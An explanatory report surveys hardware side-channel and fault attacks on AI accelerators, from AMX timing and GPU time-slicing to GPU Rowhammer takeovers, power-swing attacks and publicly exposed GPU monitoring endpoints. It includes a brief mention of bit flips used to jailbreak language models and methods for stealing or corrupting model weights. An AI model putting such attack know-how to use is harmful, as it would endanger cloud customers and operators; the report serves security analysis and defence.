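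The main test used a 24-layer Transformer that could stop after layer 12. The attack was right 81% of the time. It recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. The paper also reports a precision of 89%, the share of flagged examples that were training examples, but the 78% and 16% rates imply about 83% if the test had equal numbers of training and other examples.

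An attacker checking many records would do much worse than 81% suggests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate records were in the training data. The attack would flag about 8 of those 10, along with about 158 of the other 990, so only about one in 21 flagged records would actually have been in the training data. The attack is more useful against a record that the attacker already has good reason to believe was included.

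The model was also tiny. Its dimensions in the 2025 paper, 24 layers that are each 256 values wide, imply only about ten million weights, not counting the vocabulary. A summary table in the follow-up article, *GATEBLEED* by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, nevertheless labels it a "Billion-param LLM". The follow-up gives the training set as 784 English sentences. A network can easily memorise so few, which makes its training examples easier to spot than those of a model trained on billions of sentences. The follow-up describes the 81% as an upper bound, but attributes it to a mixture-of-experts model, whereas the 2025 paper attributes it to an early-exit one.

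The 2025 paper's 99.72% accuracy is for an easier task, detecting whether a six-layer network for reading handwritten digits had stopped early, over 20,000 trials. The researchers had padded the shorter path with dummy instructions so that both paths took the same total time, a standard defence against timing attacks. The padding didn't use AMX, so the unit still went to sleep, which revealed the early exit. Both papers also claim 99% accuracy for membership inference on this network, but they give no hit rate or false-alarm rate. An early exit is weaker evidence of membership than the 99% figure implies, because a good network will also be confident about easy digits it has never seen.

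Every fix increases power use or slows programs. Keeping AMX awake all the time increased power use by up to 12%, and keeping it asleep between multiplications made programs 35% slower. The researchers prefer to reset AMX whenever the core switches between programs. At fewer than 10 switches a second, this raised power use and slowed programs by less than 2% each, but as the rate approached 1,000, power use rose by 11.6% and programs ran 30% slower. An operator could also stop customers from sharing cores, but this would leave some cores partly idle.

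Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that removes the deepest power-down stages. According to the follow-up by Kalyanapu and colleagues, the update only partly blocks attacks over a network, and the local attack on models still works.

### Why the choice of expert matters

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts. A small component, the router, sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, the experts. The choice of experts depends on the token and its context, so a record of these choices indirectly reveals information about the text.

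In a model with 32 mixture-of-experts layers that each send a token to two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer. One layer's choice can therefore carry up to log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits of information, and all 32 layers can carry up to about 154 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. The choices in different layers are correlated, so the true total is far below 154 bits, but it could still easily be enough to identify the token.

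Two studies suggest that the routing choices in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can reveal the text it processes. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed most of the tokens in short passages from the routing choices themselves. In *MoEcho* (2025), Ding, Xu and colleagues looked for ways to observe the choices from outside, through processor caches and through GPU performance counters and address translation, and used these traces to infer users' prompts and reconstruct parts of the model's responses. The first result assumes that the attacker already has a clean record of the routing, which is hard to get on a busy server where tokens from many users pass through the experts together.

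GATEBLEED recovers much less. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with just two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22, and timed AMX to see which had run. The larger expert kept AMX powered up for longer.

| Difference between the experts | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

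The last figure is no better than chance. The paper presents its model as patterned on Mixtral, a widely used open model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so on this evidence timing AMX would not tell them apart. The attack would matter for newer designs that mix large and small experts or that use more experts for harder tokens.

The obvious software fix is to run every expert on every token and discard the unneeded results. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, this can make a model that uses two of 16 experts take up to eight times as long to run, which defeats the purpose of using only a few experts per token.

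### Taking turns on a GPU

By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs one program at a time and switches between the programs sharing it. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that a turn lasts at most about 2 milliseconds. A turn ends sooner if the program has less to do, so the length of a program's turns depends on its work.

Their attack program runs an empty loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds of GPU time. It can't finish in one turn, so the victim gets a turn in the middle. The total time from start to finish is

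T = 2.5 + v + 0.2 milliseconds

where v is the length of the victim's turn and 0.2 is the overhead of switching and measuring. If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 0.5. The attacker repeats this thousands of times to get a trace of the victim's activity. The loop does almost nothing to the GPU's memory or caches, so defences that look for unusual activity there are unlikely to notice it.

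Kim and colleagues used these traces to tell which of 20 image-recognition networks a victim was training. They report an average F1 score of 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. F1 combines the share of identifications that were right with the share of cases that the attack found. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images that the attacker had used to build the classifier and 94.0% on different images, so the pattern comes mostly from the network rather than the data. As with the power attacks, the classifier can only identify networks that it was trained to recognise.

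Other jobs on the GPU reduced accuracy considerably. The researchers ran one, two or three copies of a background program. The average score was 86% when the attacker had trained the classifier with the same number of copies running and 68% otherwise, with a worst case of 50%. They suggest that an attacker could use nvidia-smi to estimate how busy the GPU is and choose a suitable classifier. This would help, but would make the attack depend on telemetry that the operator can turn off.

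The attacker needs only an ordinary program on the same GPU. Two possible fixes are to make every turn the same length or to split the GPU into separate partitions with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, available only on server cards. Kim and colleagues didn't measure either fix's effect on performance. Equal turns would presumably waste time whenever a program had less to do than its turn allowed, and a customer confined to one partition can't use idle capacity in another.

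NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several AI programs run side by side. The researchers found that when it was on, these programs didn't take turns with each other, but they still had to take turns with graphics programs. With MPS on, the attack was 93.6% accurate at identifying which of 200 websites the Chrome browser was drawing.

### Media engines, links and memory

Programs that run side by side still share other parts of the GPU. Miao and colleagues found four that leak information under MPS: the memory clock, the video encoder, the video decoder and, on some server GPUs, the JPEG decoder. The spy program reads their state through NVML, so these are telemetry leaks, though they mostly reveal the timing of the victim's work.

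The JPEG engine is the most relevant to AI. A program that trains an image network decodes a batch of pictures, computes, and then decodes the next batch. A larger network computes for longer, so it uses the engine less. On an NVIDIA A100, a server GPU, this difference in use separated four networks of different sizes, although the paper shows it only in a graph and gives no accuracy figure. The engine also became busier whenever the program stopped training to test the model, because testing skips the backward pass. An attacker could use this to time each pass through the training data. Decoding the images on the CPU would avoid the leak.

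Five NVML readings of the video decoder per second were enough to identify, with 89% accuracy, which of 40 websites with videos a user had opened, so a limit on how often programs can read NVML would have to be very strict to help. Miao and colleagues propose giving each program a fixed share of each engine and fixing the memory clock. Fixed shares would waste capacity when other programs were idle, and a fixed clock would use more energy, but the researchers measured neither effect.

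MIG is a stronger barrier because it gives each customer separate computing cores, cache and memory, but all the partitions share the PCIe link to the host. Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven partitions and timed a copy from the host to one of them. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of partitions copying data.

The researchers first used this to build a covert channel, a side channel that two programs use deliberately to pass information. The sender copies data to signal a 1 and does nothing to signal a 0, while the receiver times copies of its own. At the fastest setting, the channel carried 6,800 bits a second with 3.3% of them wrong. A covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, such as a malicious software library that can read a secret but has no network connection to send it over. The channel's speed is a poor guide to how quickly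 an unsuspecting victim would leak.

Miao and colleagues then identified a victim's model from another partition with 93.75% accuracy, choosing among 12 small language models such as BERT and GPT-2. They used NVML's figure for PCIe traffic rather than timing. The victim kept its weights in host memory and moved them to the GPU as needed, which produces heavy traffic on the link. A model that stays in GPU memory causes far less traffic, so it would probably be much harder to identify. Giving each partition a fixed share of the link would close the leak, but each of the seven partitions would then be limited to a seventh of it, even when the others were idle.

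An attacker might not need to run code on the GPU. *Invisible Probe* (2021), by Tan, Wan and colleagues, describes an attack through a fast network card that shares a PCIe switch with the GPU. The attacker sends data through the card from another machine and measures how congestion delays it. The delays revealed, among other things, which machine-learning model the GPU was running. Renting each customer a whole GPU would not stop this if customers still share the hardware around it.

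GPU memory also leaks information through a security feature. Rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a weakness known as Rowhammer. Newer chips count the accesses to each region of memory and refresh the vulnerable rows when the count gets high. If the count reaches a maximum, the chip blocks access to the region until a refresh lowers the count. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the count includes accesses by every program with data in that region. A spy program that keeps reading its own data there will therefore encounter a long delay when another program has been using the region heavily.

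The two programs have to run at the same time, because the delay is no longer visible about three microseconds after the blocking starts. On consumer GPUs, the attack identified the running GPU program with an F1 score of up to 95%, and the 3D character that the graphics program Blender was drawing with a score of up to 98%. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a board whose CPU and GPU share memory, a program on the GPU could spy on the CPU and identify applications, websites and videos with scores near or above 90%.

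An attacker can also use the same feature to slow other programs by keeping the count at its maximum, which makes the chip block memory they need. Selected test programs ran 4.8 times slower on average. Turning the protection off would stop both attacks but expose the memory to Rowhammer again. Giving customers separate regions of memory, as MIG does, should also stop both, but would leave capacity idle, as before.

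The covert channels differ enormously in speed. The last column gives the time that each would need to send one megabyte, ignoring errors.

| Covert channel | Speed | Time for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory clock or video encoder (Miao and colleagues) | 0.5 bits a second | About 6 months |
| Video decoder or JPEG engine (Miao and colleagues) | 2 bits a second | About 46 days |
| PCIe link between MIG partitions (Miao and colleagues) | 6,800 bits a second | About 20 minutes |
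| Memory refresh (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | Over 50 kilobytes a second for each memory bank | Under 20 seconds |

Even the slowest channel could send a 128-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, but only the last two could send a useful part of a model.

### From laboratory machines to shared servers

The researchers ran all of these hardware experiments on machines they controlled, and some were quite unlike a cloud server. Kim and colleagues used a desktop computer with consumer GPUs from three generations, the newest released in 2022. They expect the method to work on systems with several GPUs, since each GPU normally schedules its own programs, but they didn't test such a system.

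Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used consumer cards. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory instead. The standard for one recent version, HBM3, includes the same refresh feature, so the leak may well occur there too. But manufacturers can choose their own limits, and an attacker would have to work them out for each chip.

The PCIe experiments come closer to a real shared server because they used a server GPU, divided into partitions that a cloud provider might rent out. But the researchers chose the victim's program and knew that nobody else was using the card. A real attacker would first have to get onto the same GPU as the victim, then separate the victim's activity from that of any other customers. With seven partitions, up to five other customers could be using the link too.

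Kalyanapu and colleagues tested AMX on a server connected to a working network that carried tens of terabytes a day. The test leaked bits from the server's memory rather than information about a model. It combined AMX with Spectre, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker make a processor briefly run instructions it should have skipped. Those instructions wake AMX only if a chosen bit in memory is 1, and the attacker infers the bit by timing the server's next response. The attack leaked about one bit every 15 seconds, and it works only if the server's own software contains suitable code.

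The test is good evidence that the AMX delay remains measurable over a network with ordinary traffic. An earlier attack that relied on a delay of about 150 cycles failed on the same network, as the averaging formula would predict. The researchers also argue that membership inference could work remotely, because their Transformer took about 500,000 cycles longer to process inputs from outside its training data. This difference, which comes mainly from the extra layers, is much larger than the wake-up delay, so an attacker could probably measure it over a network. But padding would hide it, and the researchers report the 81% only for an attacker on the same core.

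The paper also lists more than a dozen places in popular AI software where a private decision determines whether AMX runs. Kalyanapu and colleagues say in the follow-up that an attack needs such code, but that the code alone is not enough. The list therefore shows where leaks might be, and the researchers built attacks on only some of the entries.

### Encrypted chatbot traffic

A network observer doesn't have to share hardware with the victim. Chatbots often stream an answer one or a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words in each packet but not its size or when it was sent. If encryption and formatting add 100 bytes to every packet, then packets of 103, 107 and 102 bytes contain 3, 7 and 2 characters of text. The gaps between packets also give clues, because they depend on how long the model took to generate each piece.

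In November 2025, Microsoft described an attack called Whisper Leak that uses both clues to recognise the topic of a conversation. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated ones. They tested 28 language models from commercial providers, and the separation was almost perfect for many of them. Anyone could use these services, so the result is much closer to practice than the hardware attacks. The attacker could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

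The attack detects a topic that the attacker chose in advance and doesn't recover the words. False alarms are a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a whole population. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, a classifier that wrongly flags just 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms for every correct one. The researchers therefore estimated results at the 1-in-10,000 ratio. For many models, they could make the classifier strict enough to produce no false alarms in the test, but it then missed many conversations on the topic.

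Several providers changed their services after Microsoft told them about the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, so packet size no longer matches the length of the words. Mistral made a similar change. Random padding adds a little network traffic and doesn't change the gaps between packets. It reduced the attack's accuracy but didn't stop it. A provider could also send tokens in larger groups, which hides more but makes the answer appear in bursts, or mix in fake packets, which uses more bandwidth. The researchers found that neither was a complete fix.

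An attacker who can send queries may be able to learn about other people's prompts without watching their traffic. Servers often store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. A reply that starts unusually quickly could therefore reveal that someone has recently sent that text. Kalyanapu and colleagues list this kind of reuse as a possible leak, but they didn't build an attack on it. Keeping a separate store for each customer would prevent one customer from probing another's prompts, but the server would have to repeat work whenever two customers sent the same opening text.

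## How faults, contention and power swings disrupt accelerator work

A program that shares a GPU with a victim can disrupt the victim's work as well as observe it. An attacker can also disrupt the work by gaining control of the chip's voltage or causing large swings in a data centre's power draw. The victim may then get wrong results, late results or none.

Operators are most likely to notice when results stop, because a crashed GPU leaves errors in the system log and users complain. Operators can see slow results in response times, but heavy demand causes the same delays as an attack. Wrong results are the easiest to miss, because a GPU that multiplies by a corrupted number still finishes on time, draws its usual power and often reports no error.

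### Slow results

Siavashi and colleagues found that a program can slow other programs on the same machine by loading the host's CPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues slowed other programs by making the GPU's memory block their requests. Such slowdowns can spread well beyond the machine where they start.

Large training jobs magnify small delays because the exchange of gradients can't finish until the slowest GPU has caught up. Suppose a job runs on 100 hosts, and other programs delay each host, independently, in 1% of training steps. At least one host will then be late in about 63% of steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

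For inference, the damage depends on how close the server is to its limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take random times to process, the average time from arrival to answer is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where T is in seconds, μ is the number of requests that the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. A server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives eight takes half a second on average. If contention cuts its capacity to 8.5, the average rises to two seconds. Below eight, the queue grows without limit and users start to give up, so slow results turn into no results. Real servers process requests in batches, so the exact figures will differ, but delays do rise steeply near full capacity.

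A GPU's utilisation figure is a poor indicator of contention, since it can stay at 100% while every kernel takes twice as long. An operator is more likely to spot contention by recording how long a training step or an output token normally takes and comparing later times with that baseline.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row also disturbs the charge in the rows beside it, and enough accesses between two refreshes can change a bit. The attacker accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so the access checks that keep programs apart don't stop the attack.

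Researchers had studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it could flip bits in GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards, on a discrete NVIDIA card. The card was the RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud providers also rent out.

The attack barely worked. The weakest cell found flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row. The card refreshes each row every 23 milliseconds, enough time for the attack program to make about 393,000 accesses. But the memory has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. To overwhelm it, the team spread the accesses evenly over as many as 24 rows, most of them decoys, which left only about 16,000 for each row. Lin and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each of four banks, or sections of the memory, and found eight flips in all.

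### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips were enough to ruin a neural network, because some bits in a number matter far more than others. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, in a format called FP16. For ordinary values, the number is

w = (−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + M/1024)

where s is one bit for the sign, E is a five-bit exponent that sets the scale, and M is a ten-bit fraction that fills in the detail. A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. If the first exponent bit flips, 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵.

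| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 0.53125 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

A network adds up the products of many weights and inputs. A thousand ordinary products of around 0.1 each add up to about 100. One weight of 32,768 with an input of 1 contributes more than 300 times that sum, and the oversized result passes into every later layer.

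GPUHammer tested four of its bit flips on five image-recognition networks. The flips happened to fall on the same three bit positions as in the table. Two hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy, which had ranged from 57% to 80% across the networks, to 0.12% or less. Random guessing among the networks' 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

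The team shifted the victim's data at random so that each flip landed on different weights, made 50 attempts per network and reported the largest loss of accuracy. Eight attempts were enough on average to destroy almost all of the accuracy, so the attack did not depend on making all 50. The more important conditions were that the attacker shared the GPU with the victim, that the victim used a memory manager that quickly reuses freed memory, and that error correction was off.

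An operator would soon notice a model that guesses at random, even if the GPU reported no error. More selective damage is harder to spot. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used bit flips to jailbreak large language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse. A model altered this way could still score well on an accuracy test.

### From corrupted data to control of the host

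By 3 April 2026, researchers had announced three more attacks, which used bit flips to gain access to memory instead of just corrupting it. All three target the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations and are stored in the same memory as everything else. If a flip makes one of the attacker's entries point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and reach any of the GPU's memory. Page tables can also refer to the host's memory, so the attack can spread beyond the card.

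Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, used this method to read and change all of the host's memory from an ordinary GPU program. They also tested 25 GPUs and found bit flips on nearly every RTX A6000 among them, so GPUHammer's result was not due to one faulty card. A separate team reported similar access with an attack called GeForge. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the team counted 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

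Neither attack reaches the host if the machine has enabled its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that restricts which parts of host memory a device can access. But the IOMMU is off by default in the firmware settings, according to a news report quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

Turning on the IOMMU doesn't stop GPUBreach, because the GPU still needs permission to write some of the data that NVIDIA's driver uses on the host. By corrupting this data, Lin and colleagues made the driver write where it shouldn't and gained full administrator control of the machine. They also stole cryptographic keys from another program and copied a language model's weights from GPU memory. This theft was far more complete than any achieved through a side channel. The distant antenna in *Kraken*, for instance, gave only partial information about individual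 weights.

GPUBreach also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% without changing their weights, by altering one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Comparing the stored weights with a clean copy would therefore not reveal the attack.

These attacks assumed that error correction was off, which was realistic, since GPUBreach found two cloud providers that offered vulnerable cards with it off by default. Error correction takes up about 6% of the memory and, in GPUHammer's tests, slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

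### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. The kind on these cards should correct any one flipped bit in a block and detect any two. A toy version that stores each bit four times works the same way, with 1 stored as 1111 and 0 as 0000. If one bit of 1111 flips and the memory reads 0111, the nearest valid pattern is 1111, so the memory restores it. If two bits flip, 0011 is equally far from both patterns, so the memory can only report an error. If three bits flip, 0001 is nearest to 0000, so the memory changes the last correct bit too and gives the program a wrong value without warning.

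NVIDIA recommended error correction against Rowhammer in July 2025, and at the time this was sensible advice. If flips fall at random, the expected number of pairs in the same block is roughly

n(n − 1) / 2B

where n is the number of flips in a bank and B is the number of blocks. An A6000 bank has about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. With GPUHammer's average of two flips per bank, the chance that both fall in one block is about one in 8.4 million.

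But the number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, and in August 2026 *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) reported a way to cause many more flips. The attack concentrates accesses on the rows that cause flips instead of dividing them equally with decoys. It flipped an average of 14,311 bits in each A6000 bank. The formula predicts about 12 double flips per bank at that rate, and the team found 13. Across four banks on each of four card models, the team found 387 double flips and two triple flips. The RTX A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

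The team counted those flips with error correction off. It then turned error correction on and attacked an A6000 for roughly a day on each of four banks. The attack caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it wrongly "corrected". The other three card models were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers turn error correction on, so the figure of one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes on an A5000 is only a projection.

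Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At 23.5 errors a day, an attacker needs about 1.02 hours to cause one. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, a figure that Lin and colleagues take from a study of cloud machines, the card is unavailable about 23% of the time (0.3 / 1.32). This assumes that the attacker can get back onto the card after every reset. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports one reset every two hours, but the paper's figures give about one an hour.

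An operator would notice such an attack quickly. After each uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row with one of eight spares in the bank. The ninth error in a bank flags the card as eligible for replacement, and the A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. According to the paper, dishonest owners could use the attack to claim free replacements.

The wrongly corrected triple flip is much harder to notice, because the card counted it as an ordinary corrected error and the program kept running. An operator who monitors the corrected-error counter might spot the many single flips that come with an attack, but the counter mostly stops rising after a few thousand. An attacker can tell when a correction happens because a program that normally finishes in 4.5 milliseconds then takes 7.6.

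GPUThor could also take over the host with error correction on. With a triple flip, this works even if the IOMMU is on. A double flip works only with the IOMMU off, and it leaves much less time because the driver stops all GPU programs about 10 milliseconds after the error. The attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table until then, and the final steps take less than one millisecond. On the A6000, finding suitable cells without triggering uncorrectable errors took about four days, which gives an alert operator a reasonable chance to notice. Gaining access to memory then took under two minutes. With error correction off, the whole takeover took about one minute on the same card, compared with 22 hours using GPUHammer's access pattern.

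| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Greatest access shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Corrupting another program's data |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly every RTX A6000 tested | 758 | All host memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, with error correction and the IOMMU on |

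The flip counts come from GPUThor's comparison. Hu and colleagues report a higher figure for their own attack, about 2,000 flips per gigabyte, but GPUThor's count is still more than 50 times as high.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November. TechRadar reported that there was no patch. Error correction is still worth having because it corrects the great majority of bit flips and makes a takeover far slower, but it no longer rules out a takeover. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts accesses to every row, which would generally require new hardware.

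### Memory that has resisted so far

Large AI data centres mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. None of these attacks has flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100, which has HBM2e, and GPUThor failed on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also found no flips on several GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards, or on an RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X. Tom's Hardware reports that tests on GDDR7 cards also failed.

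These results don't prove safety. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte on each of the resistant models and used access patterns developed for other cards. The two GPUs with HBM in these tests date from 2020 and 2021, so the results provide little evidence about the H100 and its successors. GPUHammer mentions a laboratory study in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 accesses, so HBM is not inherently immune.

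Newer HBM and GDDR7 also correct errors inside the memory chips. This may protect against single bit flips, but it may also hide them from researchers, and several flips in one block could still defeat it. For now, the demonstrated threat is to NVIDIA Ampere workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6, and to clouds that rent out such cards.

### Voltage outside the safe range

Processors can also produce wrong results even when their memory is sound. A chip's clock gives each calculation a fixed time to finish, and transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. At 2 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 0.5 nanoseconds. Suppose the slowest path through a circuit takes 0.45 nanoseconds at normal voltage. If a lower voltage makes the path 15% slower, it takes about 0.52 nanoseconds, and the chip stores a value before the calculation has finished. A path that normally takes 0.3 nanoseconds still finishes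 in time. Some instructions can therefore fail while the rest succeed, which lets a program continue with a wrong number instead of crashing. Too much voltage can overheat the chip or break down its insulating layers and destroy it.

*PMFault* (2023) showed that attackers could use software to control the voltage regulators of server CPUs through the machines' management interfaces. By changing the voltage, they could cause faults in a CPU's calculations or disable it permanently, without physical access to the server. An operator would notice a disabled CPU at once because the GPUs in that machine would stop receiving work. A brief drop in voltage might leave no trace except a wrong result, unless monitoring software happened to take a reading during the drop.

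PMFault targeted CPUs. A plug-in GPU has its own voltage regulators on the card, so an attacker who controls the CPU's supply doesn't automatically control the GPU's. A report on voltage faults in NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in the A100, is due in November 2026, but that attack needs physical access. On this evidence, a remote voltage attack on a data-centre GPU is plausible but undemonstrated.

### Power swings across many GPUs

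An attacker might also disrupt the electricity supply just by running GPU programs. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a cloud customer whose programs make the GPUs' power draw rise and fall rapidly at a chosen rate. The customer needs only the computing time they have paid for and doesn't have to break into any system.

The danger comes from resonance. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that constantly adjust their output to match the grid's voltage. Such a system may respond much more strongly to disturbances at one frequency than at others. In a simple model, a disturbance at that frequency has about 1/(2ζ) times the effect of the same disturbance applied slowly, where ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die away. The effect is 10 times as large with a damping ratio of 0.05, and 50 times as large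 with 0.01. The attack is therefore most dangerous where the local supply relies heavily on inverters and has little damping.

Ji and colleagues ran experiments on real GPUs and real solar inverters connected to the grid. They studied the effects on larger power systems in simulations, where failures spread across a transmission network only in extreme cases. The experiments support the claim that software can create these oscillations and that the oscillations can affect an inverter, but they don't show that a cloud customer can black out a data centre or a region.

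How power swings scale up from laboratory equipment to a data centre depends on how closely the GPUs are synchronised. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the power draw of a 50,000-GPU training job swings between 35 and 7 megawatts, which works out at a swing of 560 watts per GPU. If 1,000 GPUs rise and fall together, their combined swing is 560 kilowatts. If they follow the same rhythm but each starts at a random moment, most of the swings cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, to about 18 kilowatts.

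Small timing errors matter more at high frequencies. If the GPUs' timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ seconds, the share of the full swing that survives is about

R = e^(−(2πfσ)²/2)

where f is the number of power cycles per second. With timing errors of five milliseconds, almost the whole swing survives at one cycle a second and about 95% at 10 cycles a second. At 100 cycles a second, less than 1% survives, and the GPUs do no better than if they had started at random. Reducing the errors to one millisecond would restore about 82% of the swing.

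It is therefore reasonable to assume that GPUs can act in step for slow swings, since in ordinary training jobs they already stop together to exchange gradients. Assuming the same for fast swings is a much stronger assumption, because these need precise clocks and GPUs that respond to commands with nearly the same delay. The attacker also needs the GPUs to share an electrical supply, but the cloud provider decides where a customer's work runs and may spread it over several buildings. Even if all 1,000 GPUs were in one place, 560 kilowatts would be only 0.56% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, and the batteries and capacitors along the way would absorb part of it. A small site that depends on its own solar power would be easier to disturb.

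Until equipment trips, the operator may see nothing unusual in the work itself, because the attacker's programs run normally and other customers get correct answers on time. NVIDIA's power readings are too slow to show fast swings properly, but a fast meter on the supply cable would show them clearly. If protective equipment cuts the power, every customer on that supply loses their results at once, and the operator might look for an electrical fault before suspecting a customer's program.

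## Attacks on monitoring and management software, and false readings

A power reading passes through several programs before an operator sees it, and whoever controls one of them can block or change the reading. An attacker might do this to keep accurate readings from the operator, and an operator might do it to mislead a verifier. Readings can also be wrong without interference.

### The path of a power reading

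Suppose a GPU is drawing 500 watts. The monitoring chip on the card calculates this from the current through the shunt resistors. The card's firmware, its built-in control software, collects the result, the driver on the host fetches it, and NVML reports it to other programs as 500,000 milliwatts.

In a data centre, the next program is often NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which gathers readings from all the GPUs in a server. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, publishes them on a simple web page. A monitoring system regularly fetches this page and stores the readings in a database. NVIDIA describes a popular combination in which Prometheus collects the readings, Grafana charts them on the operator's dashboard and Alertmanager handles warnings.

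Most of the detail in the GPU's power readings never reaches the database. If the GPU updates its power figure ten times a second and the database stores one value every 30 seconds, a typical interval, the database keeps one update in 300.

| Step | Who can read the figure | Who can block or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the card | The card's firmware | Someone with physical access |
| GPU firmware | The driver, and the BMC on some servers | Anyone able to install altered firmware |
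| Driver and NVML | By default, any program on the host | The operator, or an attacker with administrator rights |
| DCGM and its exporter | Anyone who can reach the web page, unless it requires a login | The same people; an outsider may be able to crash it |
| Database | Staff and programs with access | Its administrators, who can delete or rewrite old records |
| Dashboard | The operator's staff | Anyone who can edit the charts and alerts |

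The BMC offers a second path for readings that bypasses the operating system and the driver. NVIDIA recommends the BMC's interfaces for monitoring a server's basic hardware, and DCGM for monitoring its GPUs' power, temperature and utilisation. Where a BMC can also report a GPU's power, the figure usually comes from the same sensor on the card that the driver uses, so a fault in that sensor affects both paths.

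Software flaws can give people more access than the table suggests. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists such a flaw in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which divides a GPU among virtual machines. A customer in one virtual machine could read figures for the whole GPU, which other customers' work could influence. *Energon*, the attack that identified models from power and temperature, assumed such access without demonstrating it. The flaw makes that assumption more plausible, at least for servers without the fix, although the database lists no known exploitation.

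### Thousands of GPUs in public view

Between March and May 2026, Michael Katchinskiy and colleagues at Lava, an Israeli security company, scanned the internet four times for copies of DCGM Exporter that anyone could open. They found more than 2,000 servers, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Across the scans, these servers reported more than 12,000 different GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. None of the servers required a login or encrypted the page it served.

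The United States had 44% of the GPUs, followed by Romania and China. They included B300s, H200s and H100s, which are built for large AI workloads, as well as consumer cards. Lava valued the hardware at about $100 million, or roughly $8,000 per GPU, which suggests that cheaper cards made up much of the total.

Each page showed the GPU's exact model, a unique ID, its temperature, power draw, memory use and utilisation, and any errors. A competitor could have used this to see what hardware an organisation ran and when that hardware was busy. Identifying the AI model on a GPU would have been much harder, because *Energon* needed seven readings a second and exporters usually refresh their figures far more slowly.

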